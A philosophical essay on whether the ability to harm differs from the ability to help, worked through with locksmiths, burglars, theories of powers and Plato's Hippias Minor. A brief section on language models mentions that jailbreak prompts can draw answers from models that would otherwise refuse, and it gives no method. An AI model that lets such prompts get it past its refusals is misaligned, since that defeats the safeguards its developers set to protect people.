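# Is the Ability to Do Harm a Distinct Kind of Ability?

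## The question and the distinctions it needs

The ability to do harm is whatever enables an agent to injure or wrong other people. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what sort of thing it is. It may be an ordinary ability, the same one that better people use to do good, or it may be a separate ability that a wrongdoer has and a harmless person never acquired.

Suppose a locksmith and a burglar pick the lock on the same back door, in the same way, on different nights. The owner has lost her key and called the locksmith, while the burglar has no permission to enter. Does the burglar have an ability that the locksmith lacks, or do they have the same ability and use it for different purposes? And if the locksmith is so honest that he would never break in, is there something the burglar can do that the locksmith can't?

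Victorian lock-makers advertised their locks on the assumption that a locksmith could stand in for a burglar. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, describes contests in which rival firms tried to pick one another's locks, usually before a crowd, to show how the locks would fare against a thief. Alfred Charles Hobbs, who represented an American firm, became famous in London in 1851 by opening two locks that had been thought unpickable. One of them, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in a Piccadilly shop window beside an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could devise a tool to pick it. Such a contest shows how a lock would fare against a burglar only if a locksmith's skill resembles a burglar's, and Churchill calls the two "analogous". A burglar could also stand in for a locksmith. In 1824 a convicted housebreaker on the prison hulks at Portsmouth tried for several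 weeks to pick a Chubb lock and failed, and Charles Chubb used the failure to promote it. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, a handbook of 1853, took the overlap for granted. It answered the fear that open discussion of lock-picking would teach dishonesty by arguing that rogues had understood the subject long before locksmiths began to talk about it.

### The parts of the example

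A capability, or ability, is something an agent or system can do, whether or not it ever does it. A locksmith keeps his ability to pick locks while he is asleep. The physical basis of an ability is the structure that gives the agent or system that ability. For the locksmith, it is his nervous system and hands, as altered by years of practice. His picks aren't part of the basis, because he could work just as well with another set.

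The practice gave him skill, which is reliable success at opening locks and enough control to adjust when a lock behaves oddly. Someone who pokes a hairpin into a keyhole and gets lucky has no skill, although in a thin sense she was able to open the lock, because she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits the philosopher Alfred Mele with the terms for this difference. An agent has a simple ability to do anything she in fact does, while an intentional ability requires some control over the action. Philosophers disagree about what a skill is made of. Some identify it with knowledge of facts about how to do something, and others with an ability that takes practice to get and to keep. A retired ski instructor who could still teach a pupil to ski but can no longer get down the slope herself seems to have the knowledge without the ability. Similarly, it is simplest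 to say that a burglar with arthritic fingers has kept his knowledge of locks but lost the skill of opening them.

An exercise of the ability is a single use of it, such as opening the back door on Tuesday night. The end is what the agent acts for. The locksmith wants his fee and the owner back indoors, while the burglar wants her jewellery. Restraint is whatever keeps an agent from a harmful act he has the skill to do. It may be internal, such as conscience or fear of prison, or external, such as a barking dog or a neighbour at the window. Burglars have restraints too, and a man may rob houses for twenty years without ever considering hitting anyone.

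### Three questions in one

The question "Do they have the same capability?" can be about the physical basis, the skill, or the two men as whole people. A person who answers yes to one of these may have to answer no to another.

The first thing to compare is the basis of each ability. Kadri Vihvelin, who writes on free will, uses the term narrow abilities for those that an agent has through internal constitution alone. Two exact physical duplicates, governed by the same laws of nature, would have all the same narrow abilities. An exact duplicate of a locksmith would therefore share his ability to open locks. But the locksmith's honesty presumably has a basis in his brain too, so the duplicate would also be honest, and unlikely to burgle anyone. To compare a locksmith with a burglar, we should compare only the parts of each nervous system that do the lock work, leaving out the parts that determine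 what each man wants and what he is averse to. Whether those parts can be separated so neatly is an empirical question, and in people it is a hard one.

Two people can share a skill without sharing its basis. In 1854, Hobbs tried and failed to pick a lock made by Edwin Cotterill in a contest with a 24-hour limit. His tool had twelve separate wires, and he held the handle of each wire between his lips with its end against a tooth, because he thought a tooth would detect the moment of resistance better than a finger. Another picker might do the same job with a fingertip. Most people would count this as the same skill, even though the two pickers rely on different parts of the body.

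Whether a locksmith and a burglar share a skill depends on which skill is meant. Both clearly can be skilled at opening locks, but that is a small part of burglary and often no part at all. Churchill quotes a journalist of the 1850s who said that housebreakers took little interest in the great lock contests because a jemmy, a short crowbar, dealt with the best lock as easily as the worst.

Practised burglars are mostly good at choosing houses and finding the valuables in them. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) had 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people who were not offenders carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars looked the neighbourhood over more thoroughly than the other two groups before choosing a house. Once inside, they spent more time in the areas with the most valuable goods while covering less ground there,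 and they took different things. Earlier studies that Nee and colleagues review found that experienced burglars attend to signs of wealth, to cover at the side and rear and to whether anyone is at home. They tend to discount locks and alarms, because careless householders leave weak spots. In one set of experiments with photographs of houses, young burglars remembered the relevant details best, followed by offenders with no history of burglary, then police officers, then students.

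So the burglar very likely has a skill that the locksmith lacks, but that doesn't show that the harmful end makes it a different skill. Burglars have practised choosing and searching houses, and locksmiths have not. Separating the effect of the end from the effect of practice would require a comparison with people whose lawful job is to check houses for weak points, and the 2019 study compared burglars only with other offenders and with non-offenders. Nee and colleagues hold that burglars become expert much as pianists or drivers do, learning to notice relevant cues without trying, store familiar patterns in memory and act on them automatically.

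Claire Nee has nonetheless called the result "dysfunctional expertise". The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the adjective in *Measuring the Expertise of Burglars* (Schneier on Security, 2015), writing, "It's expertise." He was commenting on an earlier and much smaller study of six former burglars and six students, but the disagreement isn't about sample size. Nee's adjective describes what the skill is used for, whereas Schneier classifies the skill by how it works, and Nee's own account of burglars supports his classification.

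The remaining question is whether the two agents, each taken as a whole, can do the same things. It helps to distinguish general abilities from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, because she can do it as a rule, but she lacks the specific ability, because she can't do it here and now. Similarly, a burglar in a prison cell and a locksmith who left his tools at home both keep their general ability to open locks, but neither has the specific ability to open the back door tonight.

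General abilities also differ in how wide a range of conditions they cover. Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to pick the Bramah lock. Throughout, he had the lock to himself and kept an instrument fixed in the keyhole. Bramah's firm reasonably objected that only an experimenter could ever have such conditions. Hobbs had shown that he could pick the lock, but not that he could get through a door with that lock on it while the household slept, as a burglar would need to.

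Restraint complicates the comparison further. An honest locksmith who could break into a house but chooses not to has an ability he doesn't use. But suppose the thought of breaking into a stranger's house horrifies him so much that his hands won't hold the pick, though he still picks locks skillfully at work. Philosophers dispute whether he *can* burgle a house, since one may say either that the horror takes away the ability or that it only stops him from using it.

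The three questions can have different answers. Suppose the locksmith and the burglar trained together and became equally good at opening locks. They share a skill, and their ability to open locks may have the same kind of basis, but if one of them would freeze on the threshold, they may not be able to do all the same things. Suppose instead that the burglar knows nothing about locks but carries a crowbar. Then the two share no lock-picking skill, but both can still get into the house.

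### Where the harm comes in

The burglar's act differs from the other because the owner did not agree to it. The movements of the pick don't make it harmful, and a film of the two pairs of hands might show no difference between them. English law draws a similar distinction. Under section 9 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits burglary if he enters a building as a trespasser with intent to steal, inflict grievous bodily harm or do unlawful damage. A trespasser who had no such intent on entering also commits burglary if he then steals or inflicts grievous bodily harm, or attempts either. The definition doesn't require skill with locks, so a man who climbs through an open window to take a purse is also a burglar.

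Consent doesn't change what anyone is skilled at. When people say that a locksmith "can't" open a door until the owner has signed a form, they mean that he doesn't have permission. His skill stays the same whether she signs the form or withdraws her consent halfway through the job. *Agency and Practical Abilities* (2017), a paper in the philosophy of action, makes the general point that people don't lack an ability just because they lack the authority to use it.

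The word "harmful" can therefore describe a result, a purpose or a skill. A locksmith who believes a plausible story and lets a violent man into the man's former wife's house helps bring about a terrible result, though his purpose is innocent and his skill is ordinary. A burglar who enters a house meaning to steal but finds it empty has a harmful purpose, and he is guilty under the first part of section 9 even though he takes nothing. It is hardest to say what makes a skill harmful. People call a skill harmful when most of its uses hurt someone, or when they can think of no decent reason for learning it. Lock picking isn't harmful by that test, because locksmiths earn an honest living by it. The ability to tell at a glance which house is empty comes closer, though it would also be useful to a police officer advising householders. The fact that burglary is harmful doesn't by itself show that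 the burglar has a harmful ability, because the harm may lie entirely in the circumstances and the purpose.

### The main answers

Philosophers have defended four main answers. The first is that helping and harming use the same capability for different ends. Aristotle's doctor, in Echeñique's (2018) summary, can cure or kill with the same knowledge. The second is that capabilities are defined by what they are for, so a locksmith who opens doors for their owners and a burglar who breaks into houses have different capabilities even if their hand movements match. The third, which has a long history in theology, is that the ability to do wrong is a lack rather than a power. The fourth is that the answer depends on how finely one describes capabilities, since "opening locks" covers both the locksmith and the burglar, while "getting into occupied houses unnoticed" may cover only one of them.

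These are answers to more than one question. Someone who says that a doctor's knowledge can be used to heal or to harm is talking about a skill. Someone who regards the ability to do wrong as a lack is usually judging an agent as a whole, and could consistently accept the first claim.

### Language models

Experiments on language models bear on the question because researchers can alter a model's physical basis directly. A language model is a program that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of it. The scores depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, at first by having the model predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use alignment training to make a model follow their standards, which includes refusing harmful requests. Harding and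 Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model by its parameters and its architecture, the design that fixes how the parameters combine. They leave open whether a model is an agent. They point out that certain prompts, known as jailbreaks, draw answers from models that would refuse the same request in ordinary wording. On their account, the prompt changes what the model does but not its capability.

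## Telling capabilities apart by physical basis, by exercise or by end

To decide whether the locksmith and the burglar have the same capability, we need a rule for counting capabilities. We could count by physical basis, so that two abilities are the same if the same structure makes them possible. We could count by exercise, meaning what people do when they use their abilities. Or we could count by end, so that abilities differ when they are for different things. These rules can give different answers about the two men, and each answer also depends on how finely we describe what the men are doing.

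### Counting by physical basis

Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, separates an ability from its possessor, its exercises and its vehicle. "Vehicle" is his word for the ability's physical basis, the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it. His example is his car, which can slow down when he presses the brake pedal. The car is the possessor, each slowing-down is an exercise, and the brake mechanism is the vehicle. Unlike the brake mechanism, the ability to slow down has no length, breadth or location.

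According to Kenny, philosophers have often blurred these distinctions. Some reduce an ability to its exercises, as David Hume did when he called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. Others reduce it to its vehicle, as Descartes did when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Either mistake would lead to a hasty answer about the burglar. If an ability were nothing more than its exercises, a locksmith who had never broken into a house would be unable to do so. If an ability were its vehicle, the burglar's ability would be a thing inside him, and it would make sense to ask how much it weighed. A surgeon could destroy the ability by removing the tissue that serves as its vehicle, as a mechanic can stop a car from slowing down by removing its brakes, but the tissue would not itself be the ability.

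One can accept all this and still count abilities by their physical bases. But that method works only if each ability has exactly one basis and no two abilities share one, and abilities and their bases don't match one to one.

Electric charge is a clear case of one basis with many dispositions. Kistler, in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, lists four dispositions of an object with charge *q*. In an electric field of strength *E*, it undergoes a force *qE*. It attracts an opposite charge *q\** at distance *r* with a force proportional to *qq\*/r²*. It undergoes another force when it moves through a magnetic field, and it has a magnetic moment when it travels in a circle. These dispositions are different because each has its own trigger and result, but nothing has one of them without having all four. Kistler explains this by a single underlying property, the charge,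 and argues that without it there would be no reason for the four to go together. He thinks the case for an underlying property is even stronger for mental abilities such as speaking French, which show themselves in far more ways than charge does.

An ability can also have several bases. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though they have little structure in common. The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, whom Kistler discusses, used this fact to argue that a disposition can't be identical to its basis. If fragility were identical to the structure of the glass, and also to the structure of the biscuit, the two structures would be identical to each other. Kistler rejects their further conclusion that dispositions cause nothing, but he doesn't dispute that one disposition can have different bases. Hobbs's use of his teeth is a similar case among lock-pickers.

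Under the rule by physical basis, the locksmith and the burglar therefore have the same ability if they learned to pick locks in the same way. If one uses his fingertips and the other his teeth, they have different abilities, but the difference has nothing to do with harm.

Kistler's point about charge suggests a better use for physical bases. Suppose nobody ever had the skill to open a lock for its owner without also having the skill to open it against her wishes, and no injury ever took away only one of these skills. That would be good evidence that the two have a common basis. Finding them together wouldn't be enough, because the useful evidence comes from cases in which something could have separated the abilities but didn't. For example, apprentices may learn to cut keys and to pick locks in the same workshop, so that nearly everyone who can do one can do the other, yet someone may still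 lose one skill and keep the other.

Some abilities might have no physical basis by which we could tell them apart. Wittgenstein suggested that when a man recognises someone he saw years ago, perhaps nothing in his nervous system corresponds to the remembering. Kenny finds this hard to reconcile with his understanding of causality, but he does not rule it out. The doubt hardly arises for a manual skill such as lock-picking.

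### Counting by exercise

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave the classic statement of the rule by exercise in an article of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects*. He argues that a power is always a power to do something, so we learn what it is by looking at the act. Acts differ according to their objects, meaning what starts them or what they end in. Colour is the object of sight because it starts the act of seeing, and full size is the object of growth because growth ends in it. Sight and hearing are different powers because colour and sound are different objects.

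Aquinas limits this rule, which would otherwise require one power for seeing musicians and another for seeing stones. He says a difference in objects makes a new power only if it is a difference in what the power by its nature deals with. Sight deals with colour, and it is accidental to a coloured thing that it is a musician or a stone. One power can even cover contraries, as sight covers both black and white. A two-way capacity such as medicine is supposed to work the same way.

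Aquinas was writing about powers of the soul, so applying his rule to lock-picking, a trained skill, is an extension, though a natural one. Lock-picking deals with a mechanism of pins or levers and a bolt. Whose house the mechanism protects is accidental to the skill, just as being a musician is accidental to being coloured. On this reading, the two men have the same power.

Aquinas allows in the same article that one thing can fall under two powers when it comes under different aspects, since people both know a thing and desire it. An opponent could argue that the burglar and the locksmith likewise deal with the lock under different aspects, the burglar as an obstacle meant to keep him out and the locksmith as a useful device that has become a nuisance. That may describe how the two men think about the lock, but both have to lift the pins to the same heights, and a pupil who had learned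 to do it as a locksmith wouldn't need further lessons to do it as a burglar.

In current philosophical work on powers, a power's manifestation is what it brings about, and its stimulus is what sets it off. Philosophers disagree about whether one power can have several types of manifestation. A power with one type is called single-track, and a power with several is called multi-track. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, describes two kinds of case. A rubber band can stretch by two, three or five centimetres and spring back, and it seems wrong to credit it with a separate power for each distance. A ball's roundness enables it to roll and also to leave a hollow in a lump of clay. The philosopher John Heil counts the rolling and the hollow as manifestations of one disposition, although they differ in kind and not just in degree.

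In *Powers*, Lowe defends the opposite view, that each power has only one fundamental type of manifestation. Heil had suggested that an electron's charge disposes it both to repel other electrons and to attract positrons. Lowe asks what criterion makes the repelling and the attracting manifestations of the same power. He finds the example of the rubber band less troubling, because a single description covers every instance of its stretching.

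In the burglar example, both sides of this dispute could say that the two men have the same power. Lowe could say so because "opening a lock" describes what both men do with their picks. A philosopher who accepts multi-track powers could treat the two jobs as two tracks of a single power.

The stimulus makes more difference. Alexander Bird defends the view, which Carruth calls orthodox, that a power's identity depends on both its stimulus and its manifestation. On this view, if a telephone call triggers the locksmith's work and an empty driveway triggers the burglar's, the two men have different powers even though the lock opens in the same way. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter holds that a disposition's identity depends on its manifestation alone, so a fragile vase is simply one that can break easily. On her view, the men have the same power. It is also doubtful that the telephone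 call is the right trigger. It explains why the locksmith came to the house, but both men use their skill when they try to open the lock.

Counting abilities by stimulus gives too many even for one picker. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees has infinitely many tracks. The pins of a lock can sit at any height within a range. If each height were a separate trigger and each trigger needed its own power, a picker would have infinitely many abilities, even without distinguishing locks by owner. *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, a critical reply, objects that she never says under what conditions two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same one. Kistler's discussion of charge offers one possible condition, that nothing can have either disposition without the other.

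Multi-track powers also make it harder to find out how many powers there are. Carruth points out that two powers may manifest in the same way under almost every stimulus and differ only under one that rarely occurs. Two trainees might open every lock in a workshop equally well and differ only when a lock is frozen. An instructor who had seen them only in the workshop would have no reason to suspect a difference.

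In *The Distinction of Powers*, Meyns (2014) doubts that manifestations give us a good reason to count more than one power. Meyns argues that philosophers who refuse to draw distinctions without a reason, as everyone should, ought to accept at most one power. Such reasons are easier to find for human skills than for powers in general. If a man can no longer pick locks but still cuts keys as well as ever, that is a reason to count two skills. By the same standard, anyone who counts opening locks for owners and opening them for thieves as two skills should be able to describe a person who has learned one but not the other.

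### The circularity objection

Identifying powers by their manifestations faces a well-known objection. If a power owes its identity to its manifestation, and that manifestation is just another power, then the second power owes its identity to a further manifestation, and so on. Lowe concluded that the series either never ends or goes round in a circle, so no power ever gets an identity. *Individuating Powers* (Azzano 2023) quotes the analogy Lowe took from Bertrand Russell, that two people can't make a living by taking in each other's washing.

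Lowe's target was Bird's theory that all properties, or at least all the fundamental ones, are powers. Bird replied that the network of powers can determine the identity of each one if the network is what mathematicians call asymmetric, meaning that every power has a unique position in it. Suppose there are only three powers, A, B and C, and each has one of the others as its manifestation. If A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, all three have the same position, and the pattern alone doesn't distinguish them. If C leads to B instead, each has its own position, because nothing leads to A, two powers lead to B and one leads to C.

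Lowe conceded that positions might tell powers apart, but he denied that they explain what any power is. Tugby, in *Power Worlds and the Problem of Individuation*, illustrates this with Lowe's example of material objects. If two objects of the same kind can never be in the same place at once, we can count them by their paths through space and time, but it doesn't follow that an object's path is part of its essence. Appealing to positions also creates a new circle, because one apparently can't say which network a power belongs to without saying which powers are in the network. Tugby tries to remove this circle by arguing that every possible world has the same network, so nobody needs to specify one. Azzano argues that Lowe was wrong to treat individuation as a relation between two objects, and that the circles are a much less serious problem on a better account.

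Lock-picking avoids the objection more simply. The objection assumes that manifestations consist only of further powers, an assumption that Taylor (2021) rejects even for powers in general in *A new solution to the regress of pure powers*. The smashing of a vase involves the vase, which is an object rather than a power. Yates (2017), in *Inverse functionalism and the individuation of powers*, lets shapes and patterns help to identify powers, because one can define a shape geometrically without mentioning what it disposes anything to do. An open lock involves an object and a position in space. The bolt has moved a couple of centimetres out of the door frame, and someone could measure this without knowing what lock-picking is.

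Some skills result in someone gaining or losing an ability, as when a locksmith trains an apprentice or a thug breaks the locksmith's hand. But that gain or loss has results that an observer can describe independently, namely the locks that the apprentice opens and the injured locksmith doesn't, so the chain is short and never leads back to the skill it started from.

Theories of fundamental powers may not apply to skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, which would make lock-picking one power among many. But Bird thinks the metaphysics of powers has little to offer outside fundamental properties. Mumford's reply, *Where the Real Power Lies*, quotes him as calling its use in accounts of action and free will "just moonshine". If Bird is right, the circularity objection doesn't apply to the locksmith's skill, and if he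 is wrong, we can still answer it by pointing to the position of the bolt.

### Counting by end

Some philosophers say that every power has an end, including the powers of things without minds. *Finality revived* (Oderberg 2017) defends a version of this medieval idea. Salt's power to dissolve in water is directed towards dissolving, although salt isn't trying to do anything. But an end of this sort is just what the power does when triggered. Counting capabilities by such ends gives the same result as counting them by exercise, since lock-picking leads to open locks whoever does it. Finding two capabilities at the back door requires ends beyond the open lock, such as letting the owner in or taking her jewellery.

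Function-based accounts supply ends of that kind, because they hold that what a thing is for helps to determine what it is. A heart is an organ for pumping blood, and a diseased heart that pumps badly is still a heart. In his 1973 article *Functions*, the philosopher Larry Wright explained functions in terms of why a thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also thump, but animals don't have them for that reason, so thumping isn't their function. Tools fit the same pattern, because people make them for what they do. A hairpin that happens to open a lock isn't a lock pick, and of two identical pieces of steel, one could be a lock pick and the other a dentist's probe if they were made for those different purposes.

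People usually acquire skills, like tools, for a reason. An apprentice may learn lock-picking to let people back into their houses, while a boy may learn it from a housebreaker so that he can rob houses. On an account like Wright's, one could say that their skills have different functions and are therefore different skills.

Distinguishing skills by their purpose becomes difficult when a person's purpose changes, as it would if the apprentice took up burglary at forty. If his reason for learning determines which skill he has, then he is misusing a locksmith's skill. That seems reasonable, since a screwdriver remains a screwdriver when somebody stabs a man with it, but it means that a burglar and a locksmith can share a skill after all. If his present purpose determines which skill he has, then he acquired a new skill when he changed his mind, although his hands and his knowledge of locks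 were exactly as before. He would even switch skills within an evening if he answered a locksmith's call-out at six and burgled a house at midnight.

A function also sets a standard of failure. A heart that doesn't pump has failed as a heart. If the burglar opens the door but finds the jewellery box empty, nobody would say his lock-picking had failed, as it would have if its function were to get jewellery. The burglary as a whole has failed, though, so distinguishing capabilities by their ends is more plausible for whole jobs than for components such as lock-picking.

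Exercises are also a better guide where the end has shaped the practice. The burglars in Nee and colleagues' study probably learned to search houses by burgling them. If so, their purpose has changed what they can do, and the rule by exercise also distinguishes their skill from that of someone who helps people find lost keys. The two rules give different results only when a purpose has not changed performance. The rule by end then yields two skills that no test of performance could tell apart, which seems to me a reason to say that one skill is serving two purposes.

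### One act under many descriptions

To apply any of these rules, we have to describe the ability, and the same hand movement can be described as "lifting the pins", "opening a lock" or "breaking in". G. E. M. Anscombe made this sort of case famous in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action.

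The same reasoning doesn't carry over directly to abilities. The movement of the burglar's hand on Tuesday night is one event, however anyone describes it. But the ability to lift pins differs from the ability to break into houses, because a person may have the first without the second. Finer descriptions can therefore pick out more abilities. Taylor similarly observes that one can classify a power as "fragility" or, more narrowly, as "fragility possessed by vases". Continuing in this way would give the locksmith separate abilities to open locks, to open Mrs Jones's lock, and to open Mrs Jones's lock without her permission.

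Not all of these are worth counting. A reasonable test is whether someone could have the broader ability but lack the skill for the narrower one. Opening locks silently in the dark passes the test, because a picker who relies on good light would have to practise it. Opening a lock without permission fails, because someone who can open it with permission has no more skill to learn, even if horror at the idea would stop him from doing it.

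A description can also be too coarse. Lowe can unite many cases under one type of manifestation by finding a description that covers them all, but it is hard to say where this should stop. "Opening a lock" groups the burglar with the locksmith, and "opening something" groups both with anyone who can open a jar. The same test helps here, since many people can open jars but don't know how to pick a lock.

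### Two jobs and seven skills

A job usually combines several skills, so two jobs can partly overlap. Suppose a burglary takes four skills: opening locks, choosing a house, avoiding notice and selling the goods. Suppose a locksmith's call-out also takes four: opening locks, checking that the caller owns the house, repairing the lock and billing. Of the seven different skills involved, the two jobs share one, opening locks.

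Any measure of how similar the two jobs are depends on how one lists the skills, even when the men's abilities stay the same. On the present list, the jobs share one skill out of seven in total, or about 14 per cent, and one out of the four in each job. If one divides "opening locks" into picking, drilling and making a key, and both men can do all three, the jobs share three skills out of nine. If one instead writes "opening locks with permission" for the locksmith and "opening locks without permission" for the burglar, they share none out of eight. This last description fails the test of skill, which is a reason to reject it, but dividing "opening locks" into three is legitimate if people can learn those techniques separately.

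The burglar has three skills that the locksmith's job doesn't call for, and honest people have each of them. A police officer who advises householders can tell which house in a street is the easiest target, a wildlife photographer knows how to avoid notice, and a second-hand dealer can sell jewellery. Together with a locksmith, they have all the skills a burglary needs, and none of them learned their skills to hurt anyone.

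These four people might still be bad at burglary together, because combining skills also has to be learned. Even one person who had all the skills might not be able to combine them well. An experienced burglar has practised doing the parts in order and under pressure, and can perhaps judge from the pavement whether a lock will take too long to open before the neighbours come home. This makes the combination the best candidate for an ability that the burglar has and the locksmith lacks. But the combination needn't have a harmful end. Some companies pay people to test their security by breaking in, and these testers practise much of the same combination with the owner's consent, though they don't sell what they find.

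## One skill with two opposite results, and what choice adds

People who test security by breaking in have to know both what keeps a building safe and what lets intruders through. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates argues that every kind of expertise covers opposite results in this way. He then concludes that the person who does wrong willingly is the good person, which neither he nor his opponent is willing to accept. Aristotle kept most of the claim about expertise but rejected the conclusion about people. To do so, he had to work out what skill and choice each contribute to a harmful act.

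### Lying about sums

Socrates is questioning Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts that he once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring and sandals. Hippias has been lecturing on Homer, and says that Homer made Achilles truthful and simple and Odysseus false and wily. He also says that a truthful man and a false man are complete opposites.

Socrates asks whether false people are like the sick, who lack the power to do things. Hippias says no, they have great power, especially to deceive, and they know what they are doing. He agrees that a man who lacked the power to speak falsely wouldn't be a false man. Socrates says that someone has the power to do a thing if he does it when he wishes to, leaving aside illness and similar obstacles. Hippias has the power to write Socrates' name, for example, because he can do it whenever he likes.

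Hippias is also an expert at arithmetic. If someone asks him for three times seven hundred, he can give the right answer faster and better than anyone else. Socrates asks who would be best at giving a wrong answer every time. An ignorant man trying to speak falsely might say 2,100 by accident, because he wouldn't know it was the right answer, whereas Hippias could give a wrong answer every time. So the person best able to speak truly about sums is also best able to speak falsely about them. Socrates says the same of geometry and astronomy, and when he challenges Hippias to name any branch of knowledge in which the true man and the false man are different people, Hippias can't think of one.

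So far Socrates has made a claim only about skill. It becomes a claim about character when Hippias tries to defend Achilles, who says he will sail home but stays at Troy. Hippias says that Achilles spoke falsely against his will, because the army was in trouble, while Odysseus lies on purpose. Socrates replies that Odysseus must then be the better man, since willing liars have just turned out to be better than unwilling ones. Hippias objects that the laws are much harsher towards people who do wrong on purpose.

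Socrates answers with a long series of examples. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. A voice that sings out of tune at will is better than one that can't stay in tune, and anyone would rather have feet that limp only when their owner wants them to. An archer who misses deliberately has a better mind for archery than one who misses by mistake. In medicine, the mind that willingly harms a patient's body is the more scientific one.

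Finally, Socrates applies the pattern to justice, which he says must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both. The more powerful and wiser soul is therefore more just. But this soul also has more power to do both fine and disgraceful things, and when it does disgraceful things, it does them willingly. Since a good man is a man with a good soul, Socrates concludes that the man who willingly does wrong, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates says he can't either.

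Scholars still disagree about what Plato intended. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy* on two-way powers, as philosophers usually call two-way capacities, some think he accepted the conclusion, while others think he wanted to show that treating virtue as a craft leads to an absurdity. The words "if there be such a man" may be a hint, because Socrates famously held that nobody does wrong willingly. If he was right, the conclusion applies to no one.

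### How far the argument about sums succeeds

Knowledge of arithmetic helps much more with giving true answers than with giving false ones. Suppose an ignorant man answers by picking a whole number at random between 1 and 10,000. He will speak truly only once in 10,000 times, but he will speak falsely the other 9,999, so he is nearly as reliable at speaking falsely as an expert like Hippias.

The advantage is equal when a question has only two possible answers. If someone asks whether 91 is prime, the answer can only be yes or no. A person who could get every such question wrong could also get every one right by reversing his answers.

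Most lies also have to be believable, and expertise helps greatly with that. Nobody would believe a man who says that three times seven hundred is four, but Hippias could say 2,400 and invent plausible working. So Socrates' claim is most convincing for skilled deception, or more generally for harm that takes control and judgement. Aristotle observes in the *Metaphysics* that someone who does a thing well must also be able to do it, but someone who merely does it need not do it well. Anyone can make a patient ill by giving him enough of the wrong thing, but it may take a doctor to cause a particular illness on a particular day without arousing suspicion.

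Plato has a similar argument in the first book of the *Republic*, and it is closer to the case of the locksmith. Polemarchus, defending a traditional view of justice, says that the just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that the person who can protect an army can also steal the enemy's plans. He concludes that a good guard of anything is also a good thief of it, so the just man, who is good at guarding money, turns out to be a kind of thief.

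Here Socrates argues only from guard to thief. The reverse inference would be weaker, because a guard has to know all the ways in and a thief needs only one. Victorian housebreakers who preferred a jemmy to a lock pick could get through many doors without knowing how to build one that would have kept them out. Even Socrates' argument from guard to thief proves only that the just man would be good at stealing, and he would also have to show that the man steals in order to call him a thief.

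Many readers object that the *Hippias Minor* shifts between two senses of its key words. J. J. Mulhern distinguished words for what a person can do from words for how the person typically behaves. "False" can mean "able to deceive" or "given to deceiving". "Good" can mean "good at something" or "good as a person", and a voluntary wrongdoer is better only in the first sense.

Weiss (1981), in *Ὁ Ἀγαθός as Ὁ Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (roughly, the good man as the able man), denies that Plato changes the meaning of his words. In her reading, "the false" means those who are skilled at lying, as Hippias agreed under questioning, and the good man at the end is likewise the man skilled at justice. This makes the argument more consistent but its conclusion much less alarming. If "good" means skilled, Socrates has shown who is best equipped to act unjustly, but not whom we should admire or trust.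 The historian Theodor Gomperz, whom Weiss cites, took the argument to refute the idea that action involves only knowledge. In his view, people also have to choose their ends.

### Why heat only heats

Aristotle says that a hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both disease and health. This is because medicine is knowledge, and knowledge depends on an account, meaning a statement of what something is. Disease is the absence of health in a living body, so an account of health also explains disease, "only not in the same way", as Aristotle puts it.

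This raises a difficulty that Aristotle takes up a few chapters later. When a hot stone meets cold water and nothing interferes, the stone has to heat the water. If medicine worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to produce every result medicine can, making him healthy and ill at the same time. Since that is impossible, something besides the skill must determine which result occurs. Aristotle says it is desire or choice, where a choice is a desire that results from deliberation.

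In *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, Grgić (2020) describes how a doctor gets from the account to an action by reasoning backwards from the result. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in an even state, which requires warmth, and she can warm him now. She then acts in the reverse order, beginning by warming him. A poisoner could start from the same account and ask what would upset that even state. He would need a different plan, but he could have exactly the same knowledge of how warmth affects health.

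Most scholars have taken healing and harming to be the two exercises of medicine in Aristotle's theory. In *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026), Campbell argues instead that the exercise of medicine is knowing or contemplating what health or disease is. He points out that Aristotle often says the same knowledge covers both opposites, even in purely theoretical subjects, which don't produce anything. Aristotle also denies that thought by itself moves anyone to act. A person may know medicine and not heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether the person acts on it. Campbell concludes that a doctor who harms a patient draws on at least two powers, her medical knowledge and her power of desire.

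Some evidence also supports the usual reading. Aristotle calls every art an origin of change in something else, and contemplating health doesn't change a patient. He later says that non-rational powers each produce one thing while rational powers are "of opposites", which most naturally means that rational powers produce opposites. Campbell answers that an account can be an origin of change because the doctor's deliberation starts from it.

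On either reading, the healer and the poisoner have the same medical knowledge. The readings differ over whether the poisoning is an exercise of medicine or the joint result of medicine and a wish to harm. If it is a joint result, as Campbell holds, then "the ability to poison expertly" may describe knowledge that every good doctor has. The poisoner also has a wish to harm, which explains why he kills but doesn't add to his skill.

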